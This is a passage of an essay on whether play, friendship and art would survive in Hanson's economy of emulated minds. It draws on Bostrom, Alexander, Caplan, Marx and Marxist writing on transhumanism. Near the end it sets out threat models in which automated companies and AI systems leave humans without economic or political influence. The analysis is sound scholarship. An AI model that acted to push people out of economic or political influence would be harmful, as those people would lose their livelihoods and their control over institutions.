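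Copying poses a harder problem for Hanson because it reduces the amount of play an employer needs. Suppose a team of ten needs a month of games and shared meals before its members trust one another. A firm with a thousand human teams has to pay for a thousand of these months, while a firm that employs emulations can pay for one and then copy the team. The copies remember the games and are still friends, so friendship survives this change better than play does. Learning works the same way, because a firm can let one trainee experiment freely until she has mastered the job and then copy her a million times.

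Hanson describes other possible substitutes for play in *The Age of Em*, though he does not present them that way. Members of a team could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. Emulations might also agree to spend time in simulations they cannot tell from reality, and would then behave loyally whenever something unusual happened, in case it was a test. Either method could give colleagues some of the assurance that people now get from years of eating lunch together.

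### Friends and rest at work

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to Alexander's review, Hanson makes a similar case for rest and friendship. He writes that workers who take breaks get more done, and that this does not seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A mind that wanders from its task may notice a problem or an opportunity elsewhere. Workers who focus only on their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build good relations with colleagues and take part in office politics. Love and sex can help form such relations.

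The point about office politics is weaker than the others. Someone who wins a promotion through politics gains at a colleague's expense, and employers might prefer people who do less of it. Hanson cites no studies in the post, and friendship could plausibly lower output as well as raise it.

Suppose two emulations who are paid per contract are friends and like to keep pace with each other. Their employer gains if the slower one speeds up and loses if the faster one slows down, so he has a reason to encourage some friendships but not others. At a subsistence wage, the faster friend could not afford to slow down, even if she wanted to.

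Hanson's figures for mental work show how copying might affect rest. In a passage Alexander quotes from the book, Hanson estimates that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 percent a minute and that rest restores it at about 1 percent a minute. At those rates, an hour's work lowers performance by 6 percent and six minutes' rest restores it, so breaks take up about a tenth of the working day.

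An employer of humans has to pay for those six minutes. An employer of emulations can end the tired copy after an hour and start a fresh one from a saved file, as he could with the worker back from holiday. A worker who takes breaks does about 58 minutes' worth of full-speed work in every 66 minutes. A series of fresh copies does the same work in 60, which saves about 9 percent of the running time, before the cost of copying. Hanson expects many spurs to last about an hour for this reason. He may be right that minds need rest, but most of the workers he describes would end before getting any.

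### Art as a costly display

Bostrom agrees that play and art did not begin with modern comforts. People in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, already did many things with no obvious practical use. He considers whether such behaviour might survive as a signal that others can trust because it is hard to fake. The peacock's tail is an example, because a weak bird could not grow and carry it.

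The same logic can apply to a job applicant. Suppose a job is worth 10 credits to whoever gets it, and the employer hires anyone who can improvise a funny song. Learning this takes 4 credits' worth of practice for a quick-witted applicant and 15 for a slow one. Only the quick-witted will learn, so the song is a reliable sign of wit even if the employer has no use for songs. If many employers hired this way, competition for jobs would keep people improvising comic songs.

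Bostrom has three doubts about relying on this. One is that many displays in nature exist to attract mates, but emulations and other advanced minds may reproduce by copying, without needing a mate. Hanson expects romance to continue anyway, because emulations inherit our desire for it. That is a reason to expect love songs at first, but it doesn't give emulations who keep the desire an advantage over those who lose it.

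Displays may also have cheaper replacements. Bostrom points out that professional lenders already give more weight to bank statements than to a customer's Rolex. In the future, an auditing firm might inspect a mind directly and certify what it can do. If an audit cost the quick-witted applicant 1 credit, she would buy one instead of spending 4 credits on singing practice. The employer would still learn that she was quick-witted, but she would no longer sing to show it.

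Even where displays survive, they may not be worth having. Bostrom cites the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth. Gang violence and pursuing expensive fashions can be displays too. He says we cannot know whether future signals would be like the nightingale's song or "the toad's monosyllabic croak".

The second doubt seems to me the most serious, and Hanson's account of emulations strengthens it. He expects them to show off less than we do, partly because they are poor and partly because they already know so much about one another. Someone who has worked with a thousand copies of John doesn't need a new copy to prove himself. Hanson does think that clans would pay young members to do impressive things that older copies could boast about, so a million members might take pride in one brilliant pianist.

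### Would employers choose robot-like workers?

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, was the Econlib critic who asked why employers would not copy workaholics with little personal life. In a later summary of his view, he called it "silly" to discuss the love lives of emulations at all, because employers would pick robot-like people to copy from the start.

Caplan (2016) expects emulations to be slaves, since most people would think of them as machines and the law would not protect them. He argues that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones because their owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them. Owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them obedient. An owner of emulations could instead copy someone who was already obedient.

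Caplan also thinks fear would motivate emulations. His main example is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists could not leave, worked in fear of execution and produced a bomb quickly. Hanson had objected that slave labour under Stalin and the Nazis was not known for its productivity, and that research finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine and physical work. Caplan (2016) replied that the research covers workers who are free to quit, and that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

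Caplan argues that slave owners often used rewards as well as punishment because they did not know how much each slave could produce, so harsh quotas led to much useless punishment. An owner who killed every slave below the 90th percentile of output would lose nine-tenths of them. An owner of emulations would have a much better idea of how much each could produce, because most emulations would be copies of a few well-studied people.

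One successful bomb project is weak evidence for a general rule about creative work. It also fits Caplan's claim about fear better than his claim about personality. The Soviet physicists were brilliant people with friends and opinions of their own, and Stalin needed them for their skill in physics rather than for docility.

Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. He adds that workers in rich countries today put up with more open ranking and obedience than most foragers would have accepted. Since we can still understand all these people by comparing them with ourselves, he expects we could also understand emulations who are somewhat more submissive and hard-working than we are.

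He also doubts that slavery would be profitable. If free workers earn little more than their running costs, an owner saves little by refusing to pay them. He points out in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so unless somebody scanned people against their will, the first emulations would be volunteers who expected decent treatment.

On personality, Hanson points to today's most productive people. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, his account of a test that he and Caplan agreed on, he writes that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He says he read dozens of articles on productivity for the book and found none claiming that robot-like workers produce the most in modern jobs. He asked Caplan for citations or for the name of any worker or group that fitted the description.

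Caplan tested five random pages from the half of the book about economics, organisation and social life, and concluded that Hanson was about 80 percent wrong. Hanson reviewed these verdicts and counted 12 disagreements in 19 usable cases, or 63 percent. Six of the 12 arose only because Caplan assumed emulations would be robot-like, and without those the figure drops to about 31 percent.

Hanson had already argued in *My Questions For Bryan* that most of his forecasts, such as low wages and the frequent use of spurs, did not depend on the workers' personalities. That may well be true of wages, but the forecasts that matter here, about friendship and love, do depend on personality.

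I find Hanson more convincing than Caplan about today's workers. But the most productive of them do whole jobs over whole careers, and they have to find clients, choose projects and keep their colleagues' support. A copy that exists for one hour to check a contract needs few of those abilities, and Hanson expects such copies to do most of the work. An employer might still copy the sociable lawyer because she is the one who learned the job well, but he doesn't need her social life to continue after that.

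Alexander worries more about what employers would do to the copies than about whom they would choose. Hanson allows in the book that tweaks might greatly reduce emulations' desire for sex and close relationships without making them less productive, and that many of the most productive emulations might accept this. Alexander, a psychiatrist, says he could already do something similar to a patient's sex drive with a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil. He expects employers to go further and keep every worker on the equivalent of a powerful stimulant. The usual side effects would hardly matter, since emulations have no bodies to harm and an employer could replace a damaged mind from a backup. An employer who controlled the brain's reward centres could even produce workers who never wanted to think about anything but their task.

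Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander is a counterexample to his own theory. Alexander has a demanding job and still writes long, careful essays, and Hanson doubts that drugs that kept him focused on his immediate tasks would make him much more productive. Hanson says there would be demand in an emulation economy for many copies of Alexander "pretty much just as he is". Human habits and mental abilities arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson thinks it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to discard most of them and start again.

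A reader commenting on Hanson's post replied that small edits would be enough. A firm would prefer a version of a worker who did the same job with 10 percent less computing, and the researchers who made the edit could charge a share of her wages. Alexander notes that they could also test an edit on thousands of identical copies in a randomised trial and restore any subject who died.

Hanson's case therefore depends heavily on minds staying hard to edit. The assumption is reasonable for the first emulations, because engineers could copy a brain long before they understood it. But the economy he describes would reward anyone who learned how to remove a costly habit without making the emulation worse at its work.

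### How long usefulness protects them

Hanson has little doubt that emulations would play about as much as people usually have, "at least during the early em era". He says he cannot offer much assurance about the indefinite future because nobody can about anything so distant, but he sees no specific reason to expect play to disappear.

Bostrom and Alexander argue that cheaper substitutes may come to serve the same purposes as play, friendship and art. Competition rewards employers for having rested workers and teams that trust one another, however they get them. Good substitutes for friendship and play are hard to find for human workers, but employers of emulations would have some from the start, because they could reuse a single holiday or month of team-building as often as they liked.

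Hanson expects the parts of the mind that support social life, and those we share with most other mammals, to last longest. If he is right, friendship and play should outlast the wish to make art. He also expects the age of emulations to last a year or two by our calendar. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience that as one or two thousand years, so even a forecast limited to the early part of the age could cover many working lives. Researchers running at the same speed would also have centuries to learn how to edit minds.

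## The Marxist view that capital is the cause

Bostrom and Hanson both imagine employers who keep a habit while it is profitable and drop it once something cheaper does the same job. Karl Marx thought such employers were specific to capitalism, an economic system in which private owners of workshops and machines produce goods to sell at a profit. Capitalism had not always existed, and he expected it to end. If he was right, people could keep efficient machines without giving up friendship, play and art.

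### Alienation

Ellen, a hypothetical worker in a Staffordshire pottery, paints roses on dinner plates. She has loved drawing since childhood, and the owner hired her because she is good at it. Marx described four aspects of alienation in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, and her job has all of them.

The plates belong to the owner, and Ellen cannot afford to buy them. Marx writes that labour produces palaces for the rich and hovels for the worker. Each crate she fills also adds to the money the owner can use to build another kiln and hire cheaper painters, so the harder she works, the more powerful he becomes and the more she depends on him.

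The painter's work belongs to her employer, as the plates do. An overseer chooses the pattern and the pace, she paints the same rose several hundred times a day, and she would stop tomorrow if she could live without the wage. Marx wrote that the worker "in his work feels outside himself". He is at ease only when eating, drinking or resting, which animals also do.

Ellen's job also separates her from what Marx calls her species-being, the capacities that make her human. Bees and beavers build only what they or their young immediately need. People can decide what to make and why, and can make things "in accordance with the laws of beauty". Marx says people truly produce only when physical need is not driving them. Ellen is unusually gifted in this way, but she uses her gift to buy food. This comes close to what Bostrom fears, except that art has not disappeared from her life. She paints far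 more than any amateur does, but no longer for its own sake.

Finally, alienation separates people from one another. The woman at the next bench might have been Ellen's friend, but she is also competing for Ellen's job, and the owner sees both of them as costs. Marx deduces this separation from the rest of his theory, but elsewhere in the manuscripts he reports something that does not fit it very well. French socialist workers first met to spread their doctrine, then found that they needed the company. They no longer had to use smoking or drinking as an excuse to meet, because conversation was reason enough. These men still formed friendships under capitalism, and meetings that began as a useful activity became one they valued for itself, which is the reverse of what happened to Ellen's painting.

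Philosophers now distinguish subjective alienation, the feeling of estrangement from one's work, oneself or other people, from objective alienation, an actual separation from one's own capacities, whether or not one feels it. Marx mostly treated the two together. Ellen has both. If the owner let the painters sing and gossip, she might come to look forward to her days, but she would still be painting his rose at his pace. In *The Holy Family* (1845), Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote that the propertied class suffers the same estrangement as the workers but feels at ease in it. An employer who could edit minds could make workers feel at ease too, while leaving them objectively alienated.

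### What saving costs

In the same manuscripts, Marx mocks the economists of his day for admiring the worker who takes part of his wages to the savings bank. He writes that your capital grows the less you eat, drink, buy books or go to the theatre and the dance hall, and "the less you think, love, theorise, sing, paint, fence". The money could buy most of these pleasures, but spending it would reduce the saver's capital, so the saver uses it to make more money. Marx adds that anyone who wants to be really economical must also save on sympathy and trust.

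The list closely resembles the one Bostrom drew up 160 years later, and Marx's saver gives up what Hanson would call "frills". But Marx was satirizing a doctrine, so the passage is weak evidence of how English workers lived. By his own account, many of them had barely enough to eat, let alone to save.

### The fight over the working day

Marx later worked out why an owner gains from a longer day. Suppose Ellen needs six hours to produce the equivalent of her wage. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx calls this necessary labour. Any hours she works beyond that are surplus labour, and the owner keeps what she produces in them. A seven-hour day gives him one hour of surplus labour, equal to 16⅔ percent of the necessary labour. A nine-hour day gives him three hours, or 50 percent, and a 12-hour day gives him six, or 100 percent.

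The owner has bought Ellen's capacity to work for a day, but the bargain doesn't fix how long the day is. She has to sleep and eat, and Marx grants that she also needs time for her "intellectual and social wants". But he calls both limits elastic, and he found working days of eight to 18 hours. The owner has a right as a buyer to use what he has paid for, and Ellen has an equal right as a seller to refuse to let him wear it out. Marx writes that "between equal rights force decides", so the length of her day depends on which of them is stronger.

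Some writers thought that the owner's self-interest would protect the worker. Marx quotes Malachy Postlethwayt, an eighteenth-century writer on trade, who cited the proverb about all work and no play and argued that English craftsmen were ingenious because they could relax in their own way. Hanson makes much the same argument about emulations. An opponent of Postlethwayt proposed in 1770 to shut paupers in a "House of Terror" and make them work 12 hours a day. In 1833 Parliament cut the working day of 13- to 18-year-olds in four industries to the same 12 hours, and Marx remarks that manufacturers greeted this as the end of English industry.

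Postlethwayt may well have been right about craftsmen, but a mill owner could replace a worn-out worker with someone from Ireland or the farming counties. Marx compares this with slavery. According to an account he quotes, planters had a reason to keep slaves healthy only while new ones were hard to get. Once traders could supply more, it was profitable to extract the most work in the shortest time. Marx says that cotton planters in the American South sometimes used up a person's life in seven years. The usefulness of rest protects workers only while they are expensive to replace, and an emulation would be the cheapest worker to replace because her employer has her on file.

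A kind owner could not do much about it either. Marx writes that overwork does not depend on the individual capitalist's good or ill will, because competition imposes the system's rules on him as "external coercive laws". A footnote gives an example from Ellen's trade. In 1863, 26 pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for a law to limit child labour because they did not believe that any agreement among themselves would work. Mill owners who obeyed the Act of 1833 had already complained to Parliament about rivals who broke it.

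Competition also kept workers from cutting their hours. When the factory inspector Leonard Horner had mill hands in Lancashire questioned, about 70 percent favoured a ten-hour day. Most of the men working 12 to 15 hours said they would rather work ten for less pay, but that if they refused the longer hours, somebody else would take their places at once.

Competition also shaped how the owners lived. Marx describes the capitalist as one wheel in a mechanism, who must keep enlarging his business to preserve it and so comes to regard his own pleasures as a theft from it. In the early 1700s, a Manchester manufacturer who served his guests a pint of foreign wine set the neighbours talking, but by Marx's time some extravagance had become a business necessity, because a man who looked rich could borrow. Costly display therefore preserved some luxury under competition, as Bostrom thought it might.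 But the luxury went to the owners, and lenders who could inspect a borrower's mind directly would rely less on such display.

### What Marx adds to the competition argument

None of this requires anyone to intend harm, and to that extent Marx agrees with Bostrom and with Alexander's principle that competitors end up sacrificing whatever does not help them win. Some of Marx's followers describe this competitive selection in almost the same terms. Steinhoff (2021), in *The Oppression of Nature and the Latent Transhumanism of Marxism*, describes capital as a system that keeps itself going by eliminating social relations that do not help it grow, and treats the greed of individual capitalists as a surface effect.

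The disagreement is over what people compete for. Marx points out that Athenian aristocrats, Norman barons and Romanian boyars also lived off other people's surplus labour, but they mostly wanted things to use, and one person can use only so much. An owner who produces for money has no such limit. As evidence, Marx says that in the ancient world masters worked people to death mainly in gold and silver mines, where the product was money itself. Slavery in the American South likewise became deadlier as cotton exports grew. On this view, the cause is production for profit, which people did without for most of history and could do without again.

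### Free time as wealth

In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks from 1857 and 1858, Marx quotes an 1821 pamphlet that calls a nation truly rich when people work six hours instead of 12. Angry Bear's *Alienated labour and disposable time* (2024), a blog post on these notebooks, highlights his statement that "the whole development of wealth rests on the creation of disposable time". Marx adds in a footnote that free time for society as a whole includes time for science and art. Angry Bear suggests that the worker loses time itself, since her surplus labour creates free hours that other people enjoy.

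If a press that prints roses cuts Ellen's necessary labour from six hours to three, she could go home three hours earlier and live as well as before. But under capitalism her day stays at 12 hours, and the owner's surplus rises from six hours to nine. Marx predicts, in a passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, that once workers keep their own surplus labour, "disposable time will grow for all".

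Marx's best-known statement of the goal is in the third volume of *Capital*, in a passage that Steinhoff quotes at length. Marx says that people will always have to do some work to stay alive, and can at best share it out sensibly and do it with little effort. The "true realm of freedom" begins beyond that work and consists in "the development of human powers as an end in itself", which is nearly a definition of non-instrumental activity.

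It also differs from what Marx wanted in 1844, when he hoped that work itself would become free and creative, so that Ellen would paint plates she cared about. Later he seems content for her to mind the press for a few hours and paint at home. The later hope suits an automated economy better, because it does not require printing roses to be satisfying work.

### Cohen on output and toil

Marx's arithmetic depends on the theory that the value of goods comes from the labour used to make them, which few economists now accept. The philosopher G. A. Cohen reached a similar conclusion without that theory in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He argued that when productivity rises, people can make either the same goods with less toil or more goods with the same toil, and that capitalism is biased towards more output even where people would be better off with less toil.

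Suppose 100 painters in a pottery produce 10,000 plates in a ten-hour day, and a new technique doubles their speed. If the owner sends everyone home after five hours on full pay, he sells as many plates as before and his profit does not change. If he keeps them for ten hours, he has 20,000 plates to sell and will probably earn more, even at a lower price. He could also dismiss 50 painters and halve his wage bill, and those 50 would look for work making something else. The painters get their afternoons off only if he chooses the one option that does not raise his profit, and rivals who choose otherwise can use their larger profits to undercut him.

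Firms then have to find buyers for the extra goods, so they advertise. Cohen observed that nobody has a comparable reason to pay for advertisements promoting shorter working hours. He did not deny that unions and laws could counter this bias, which he thought had done some good while most people were poor. But he objected that a rich capitalist society keeps using its progress to produce more goods when it could use more of it to give people free time.

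One can object that firms compete for workers as well as customers, so an owner who offered a shorter day at lower pay should attract the people who wanted one. Historical records of working hours would show how far this has happened. Either way, the objection is weaker for digital workers, because their employers can copy an applicant who is willing to work the longer day.

### If the workers owned the hardware

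Cohen's argument and Bostrom's give different results when digital workers own the machines they run on. The emulation in the earlier example costs 16 credits a day to run and earns 1 credit an hour for 16 hours. A Marxist would ask how much of that 16 credits is profit. If 10 credits pay for electricity and repairs and 6 go to the hardware's owner as profit, emulations who owned the hardware jointly could each cover their costs in 10 hours and spend the other 6 with their friends, without producing any less per hour. This gain is easy to overlook if one treats the running cost as fixed.

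But the gain will not last if members can copy themselves freely. A member who prefers making copies to spending time with others works the extra six hours and puts the 6 credits towards hardware for another copy, who then does the same. As the copies compete for work, hourly pay falls. When it reaches about 0.63 credits, 16 hours of work barely cover electricity and repairs, so everyone is back to a 16-hour day although nobody is taking a profit.

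Common ownership therefore frees time only if the owners also agree on how many copies to make. Marx would probably have expected them to agree, since he wanted the "associated producers" to run the economy together. But then much of what he expected from the end of capitalism would come from that agreement instead.

### Marxists on post-human workers

Several Marxists have asked what capitalism would do with nonhuman minds. The best-known book on the subject, *Inhuman Power* (2019) by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, warns of a "capitalism without human beings". In *Marxist Transhumanism?*, Noonan (2021) takes the phrase to mean a world where a tiny ruling class controls intelligent machines that satisfy its every whim, while everyone else becomes a miserable surplus population. The book also predicts that "no-longer-human beings would make obsolete those who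 decline transformation" (quoted in an essay in the Marxist journal New Proposals, 2021).

The book also discusses whether a machine could be a worker in Marx's sense. In his theory, a machine passes on to its products only the value it loses as it wears out. A press that costs £1,000 and prints a million plates adds a tenth of a penny to each. Only labour adds more value than it costs. Ross (2021) argues in *Transhumanism As the Evolution of the Real Subsumption of Labour Under Capital* that an owner who replaces a worker with a machine saves a wage but adds less new value to his goods, so each replacement yields less profit than the one before. If that is right, a capitalism whose workers were all machines would have no source of profit, and the all-work economy could not stay capitalist for long.

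Kjøsen had addressed the problem in a 2013 essay, "Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?". *Inhuman Power* argues that a machine with abilities as general as ours might count as labour. Marx was thinking of looms and steam engines, which do one thing and cannot offer their services to anybody. Ross disagrees, holding that living labour and machinery differ in kind, and that merging them would put an end to human beings and complete capital's absorption of the worker.

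Hanson's contract lawyer is a difficult case for Ross. She borrows to pay for her hardware, sells her time and can turn down a low wage, so her relation to her employer is the same as Ellen's. An AI system that a company owns outright is more like a slave, but Marx wrote that cotton planters extracted surplus labour from slaves too. In Hanson's argument, wages fall because copies are cheap, whether or not the copies create value as Marx understood it, so that question matters little for friendship and play.

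Ross argues that once governments enforced shorter hours in the 1860s, owners turned to machinery to get more out of each hour. In the twentieth century they also learned to profit from people's time off, for example by selling the attention of television audiences. He fears that people who had become digital would create value for somebody else all the time, without pay.

Play might then survive because it earned money for someone other than the players. This is milder than Bostrom's prospect, since a fan can watch a match for its own sake even while a broadcaster sells her attention. But the broadcaster decides what to show, and will drop the match as soon as something cheaper holds the fan's attention equally well.

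Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, examines transhumanism, the movement for using technology to improve human bodies and minds far beyond their present limits. Transhumanists hope for longer life, higher intelligence and greater wellbeing, but Thomas notes that they discuss wellbeing least, which he links to the difficulty of measuring it. He argues that transhumanism and advanced capitalism both tend to treat everything as a means to an end, and that this crowds out plurality, inclusion and open questioning.

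Many transhumanists trust individual choice, saying that each person has the right to alter their body or refuse to. That right would do little to protect an emulation whose rivals had all accepted an edit that made them 10% cheaper to run.

### Whether Marxists could welcome a post-human future

Steinhoff and Kjøsen edited the issue of New Proposals on whether Marxism and transhumanism are compatible. They concede that most recent transhumanists have sided with capital. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, expects machines to exceed human abilities in every respect, yet still sees a need for "business models" afterwards. But the editors consider this connection a historical accident, and note that the movement's forerunners include early socialists such as the biologist J. B. S. Haldane.

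In his own essay, Steinhoff argues that Marxism leads to transhumanism because Marxists hold that history made human nature and that people can remake it. He quotes Leon Trotsky, who imagined that people under communism would take conscious control of their breathing, digestion and reproduction and turn themselves into a "higher social biologic type".

Noonan replies that a Marxist transhumanism is impossible because the two movements are trying to solve different problems. Marxists want to end exploitation and alienation among beings who need food, shelter and one another. Transhumanists, as he defines them, want to escape bodily limits altogether, and the logical end of that is a superintelligence that can have anything by thinking of it. He believes that needs tie people together, as when someone has to put her own plans aside to help a friend, and that a mind that needed nothing would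 have no such ties. He adds that political struggles concern the near future, whereas he expects such a superintelligence to take longer than decades and probably longer than centuries.

Progress in AI since 2021 has made that last estimate look much too cautious. Emulations near subsistence need hardware and paid work as badly as Ellen needs bread, so Noonan's definition also leaves out the post-humans who matter most here. He finds a better description of their situation in what he calls the "nightmare view" of Marx's later writings, in which capital programs each moment of workers' lives to serve its own expansion and leaves no room for creativity or company.

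### Alienation without a human nature

Marx's theory seems to require a fixed account of human nature. Ellen's job separates her from her capacities only if she has them, and a post-human worker might not. If an employer edits Ellen's emulation to remove her wish to draw, it is hard to say that her job frustrates a capacity she no longer has.

Marx describes the essential human capacity in very general terms. He says, roughly, that people can make their own activity "the object of their will", meaning that they can consider what they are doing and decide whether to go on. Ellen's emulation can do that as well as Ellen can, so unedited emulations are no problem for the theory, but edited ones are. Steinhoff's view that human nature is a historical process makes edited emulations harder to deal with, because an employer's edit would then be part of that process.

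The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi rebuilt the theory without any such premise in *Alienation*, which appeared in German in 2005 and in English in 2014. She calls alienation a "relation of relationlessness", meaning that a person has a job, a role or desires but cannot make them her own. One of her examples is a young academic who marries, moves to the suburbs and finds his life running along as if he had never chosen it. In her account, he is alienated because he no longer experiences these things as matters he could question and decide, even though nobody forced him into them and suburban life doesn't violate human nature.

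The same test applies to any kind of mind. If Ellen's emulation loves painting roses, the test is whether she could grow tired of them, try a tulip or leave. An edit that made these thoughts impossible would alienate her in Jaeggi's sense, even if she were happy. A copy that lasts an hour has little chance to make anything her own.

This breadth also limits Jaeggi's account, which concerns how someone relates to her life and not what the life contains. An emulation who thought the matter over freely and chose to practise contract law at all hours would therefore not count as alienated. Marx could say that she was missing something human, but without his premise, Jaeggi's theory gives no special reason to mind the loss of friendship, play and art.

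### Rivalry without capitalists

If capital is the cause, producers with no capitalists over them should be free of the pressure. The Marxist Rosa Luxemburg conceded around 1900 that workers' cooperatives still faced it as long as they sold in a capitalist market. Their members had to drive themselves as an employer would have, or the cooperative failed. The Soviet Union is a larger test because it abolished private ownership of factories.

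In 1929 the Soviet government began moving industry to a continuous week. Workers had every fifth day off, but on different days, so that the machines could run without stopping. Couples and friends often had no free day in common, and one complaint in the party newspaper *Pravda* was that a holiday spent alone was no holiday. No one was seeking private profit, but a plan to raise output had still broken up the time that people spent together. Machines were also neglected because no single crew was responsible for them, and the government retreated from the scheme within a few years.

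Other drives followed. In August 1935 the miner Aleksei Stakhanov cut 102 tonnes of coal in one shift, about 14 times his quota, while helpers propped up the roof behind him. Newspapers made him a hero, workers across the country tried to match him, and managers raised the quotas. In 1940, with Europe at war, a decree lengthened the usual working day from seven hours to eight and made it a crime to leave a job without permission.

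Soviet leaders attributed their haste to rivalry with other states. Steinhoff quotes Lenin as saying in 1918 that it was necessary to "master the highest technology or be crushed". Stalin said in 1931 that the country was 50 or 100 years behind its enemies and had ten years to catch up.

Marxists can reply that these enemies were capitalist. Marx noted that slave owners and boyars, who were not capitalists, drove people much harder once they were selling to a world market that capitalists dominated. Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist, applied a similar idea to the Soviet Union in 1948. He called its system state capitalism, arguing that military competition with the West forced the state to behave like one enormous firm and build up heavy industry at the workers' expense.

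This explains where the Soviet Union's rivals came from, but it does not show that a world without capitalists would have no rival states. Marx thought that people who produce things for use eventually have enough. A state that fears its neighbour may never have enough tanks, because the number it needs depends on how many the neighbour has. States were arming against each other long before capitalism, and in 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their common border although both governments called themselves Marxist.

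Cliff's followers would answer that both were state capitalist. But if every state that drives its workers to keep up with a rival counts as capitalist, ending capitalism also requires ending rivalry between states, which is the problem Bostrom wanted a singleton to solve.

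## What becomes of people the economy no longer needs

Marx expected machines to free the afternoons of painters like Ellen once the painters owned the machines. If machines ran the whole pottery and designed the plates, her mornings would be free too, but she would need something to live on.

Writers disagree about what will happen to people who stay human while emulations or AI systems do the work. Some expect them to lose their influence over companies and governments, and perhaps eventually their livelihoods. Others expect them to live well on income from property, with so little need for effort that they may wonder what is worth doing. This second future is the reverse of the all-work-and-no-fun scenario, because the only activities left to people are those they do for their own sake.

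### A company with no people in it

Alexander set out the pessimistic forecast in *Ascended Economy?*, a post he wrote soon after reviewing *The Age of Em*. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the human race, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A suburban mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants something beyond that.

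Then the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm that searches for better designs, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with superintelligent business software. Each replacement raises profits. A venture capital fund, also run by software, replaces the human shareholders. Finally the mother disappears, and the company makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other companies. If this happened everywhere, banks without people would lend to companies without people, which would build mines, roads and robot factories for one another. Alexander calls the result "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

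A statistician could not tell from the output figures that anything had gone wrong. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that advanced AI could let output grow without people flourishing, much as it could let production continue without human labour. Ruan would measure value by how much something adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened without it. By that standard, the batteries are worth nothing once no person benefits from them, even indirectly. Ruan would revise the theory if AI systems turned out to be sentient, so this verdict might change if the trucks were.

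The early steps in Alexander's story are easier to believe than the last one. A company saves a wage when it replaces a worker, but it gains nothing by losing a customer, so somebody else has to buy the batteries. Alexander imagines two companies that could provide all the demand each other needs, one making mining robots out of steel and the other using mining robots to produce steel. Each will sell its product for money or barter it for the other's at a good enough price.

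Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 30 tonnes before it wears out. That is enough steel to build three robots, which can produce enough for nine, and the tenth round yields 59,049 robots without any human buying steel. If each robot produced only 10 tonnes, the number of robots would stay the same, and at 8 tonnes it would shrink. A real loop would also have to include electricity, computer chips, spare parts and the factories that make them. Alexander does not know whether a whole economy could run as a closed loop like this.

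Alexander then gives a good argument that it would not. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other customers. Later companies could sell to earlier ones, so a chain of customers leads from every steelworks back to a person who wanted something. No one wants an endless loop of steel and robots, so no one would pay to set one up. Ownership works the same way. A fund may own a fund that owns a company, but people put up the original money, and he thinks the chain of owners must end with them.

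A loop could still form by accident. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a textbook on fly genetics above $20 million. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at about 1.27 times, so both prices rose by roughly 27 percent each round. Nobody paid that much, and the price collapsed once people noticed. A loop of steel and robots would need ore, land and power, and the owners of those resources would have to agree to keep supplying them.

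Alexander also worries about long supply chains. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each serves the next slightly imperfectly, the mine's work could end up having little to do with what the customer wants. As a crude illustration, if 99 percent of each layer's work served the next layer, only about 37 percent of the mine's work would serve the customer. Alexander is not sure, for example, which human need is served by a contemporary proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit tiny delays in the signals between the two markets.

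Alexander would worry even about an economy that remained tied to human owners. He grants that governments and charities might give every citizen some shares, and that people might then enjoy absurd luxuries like glacier water from Pluto. But companies already damage forests, fund biased science and hunt for loopholes in the law, and a company with no people in it would have only the scruples that somebody had managed to program. Alexander describes a ride-hailing service that takes Bitcoin and pays anyone who lends it computing power. The police could arrest the programmer, but they could not shut down the service without arresting every driver and passenger. He adds that software told to maximise shareholder value might do so whether or not the shareholders were alive to benefit.

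Lawyers have begun to consider simpler cases. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) gives the example of a newsletter that software compiles from the web and emails to subscribers. It could keep running after its owner had forgotten it or died, and if nobody could trace an owner, a court would have no one to fine.

Alexander did not expect an ascended economy, because he thought superintelligence would arrive too suddenly for one to form. But he thought something like it would follow from Hanson's assumptions if the workers were not humanlike emulations. In that respect, the world of 2026 is closer to Alexander's version than to Hanson's.

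### How people could lose their influence

Alexander's chain of customers protects people only while they have money to spend. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their economic power and most of their other influence even if no machine tried to seize either.

Kulveit later gave the shortest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. Civilisation serves people as well as it does mostly because they are useful to it. Economies need their labour, states need their support, and culture spreads through their minds. If human thinking stops being useful, one should expect all three to serve people less well.

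Companies pay wages because they need workers. Workers spend their wages on food, houses and football boots, so other companies make those things. If machines do all the work, people without property have nothing to spend, and companies have no commercial reason to make anything for them.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who ruins the taxpayers soon runs short of money, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. The usual comparison for an automated government is a rentier state, which lives on revenue from oil or minerals and can therefore give its citizens less attention. A government with automated offices, an automated army and revenue from AI companies would need its citizens even less.

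Culture has depended on people to pass it on, and a creed that left its followers starving or childless tended to lose the people who could do so. AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas without eating or having children, so ideas that are very bad for people could still spread.

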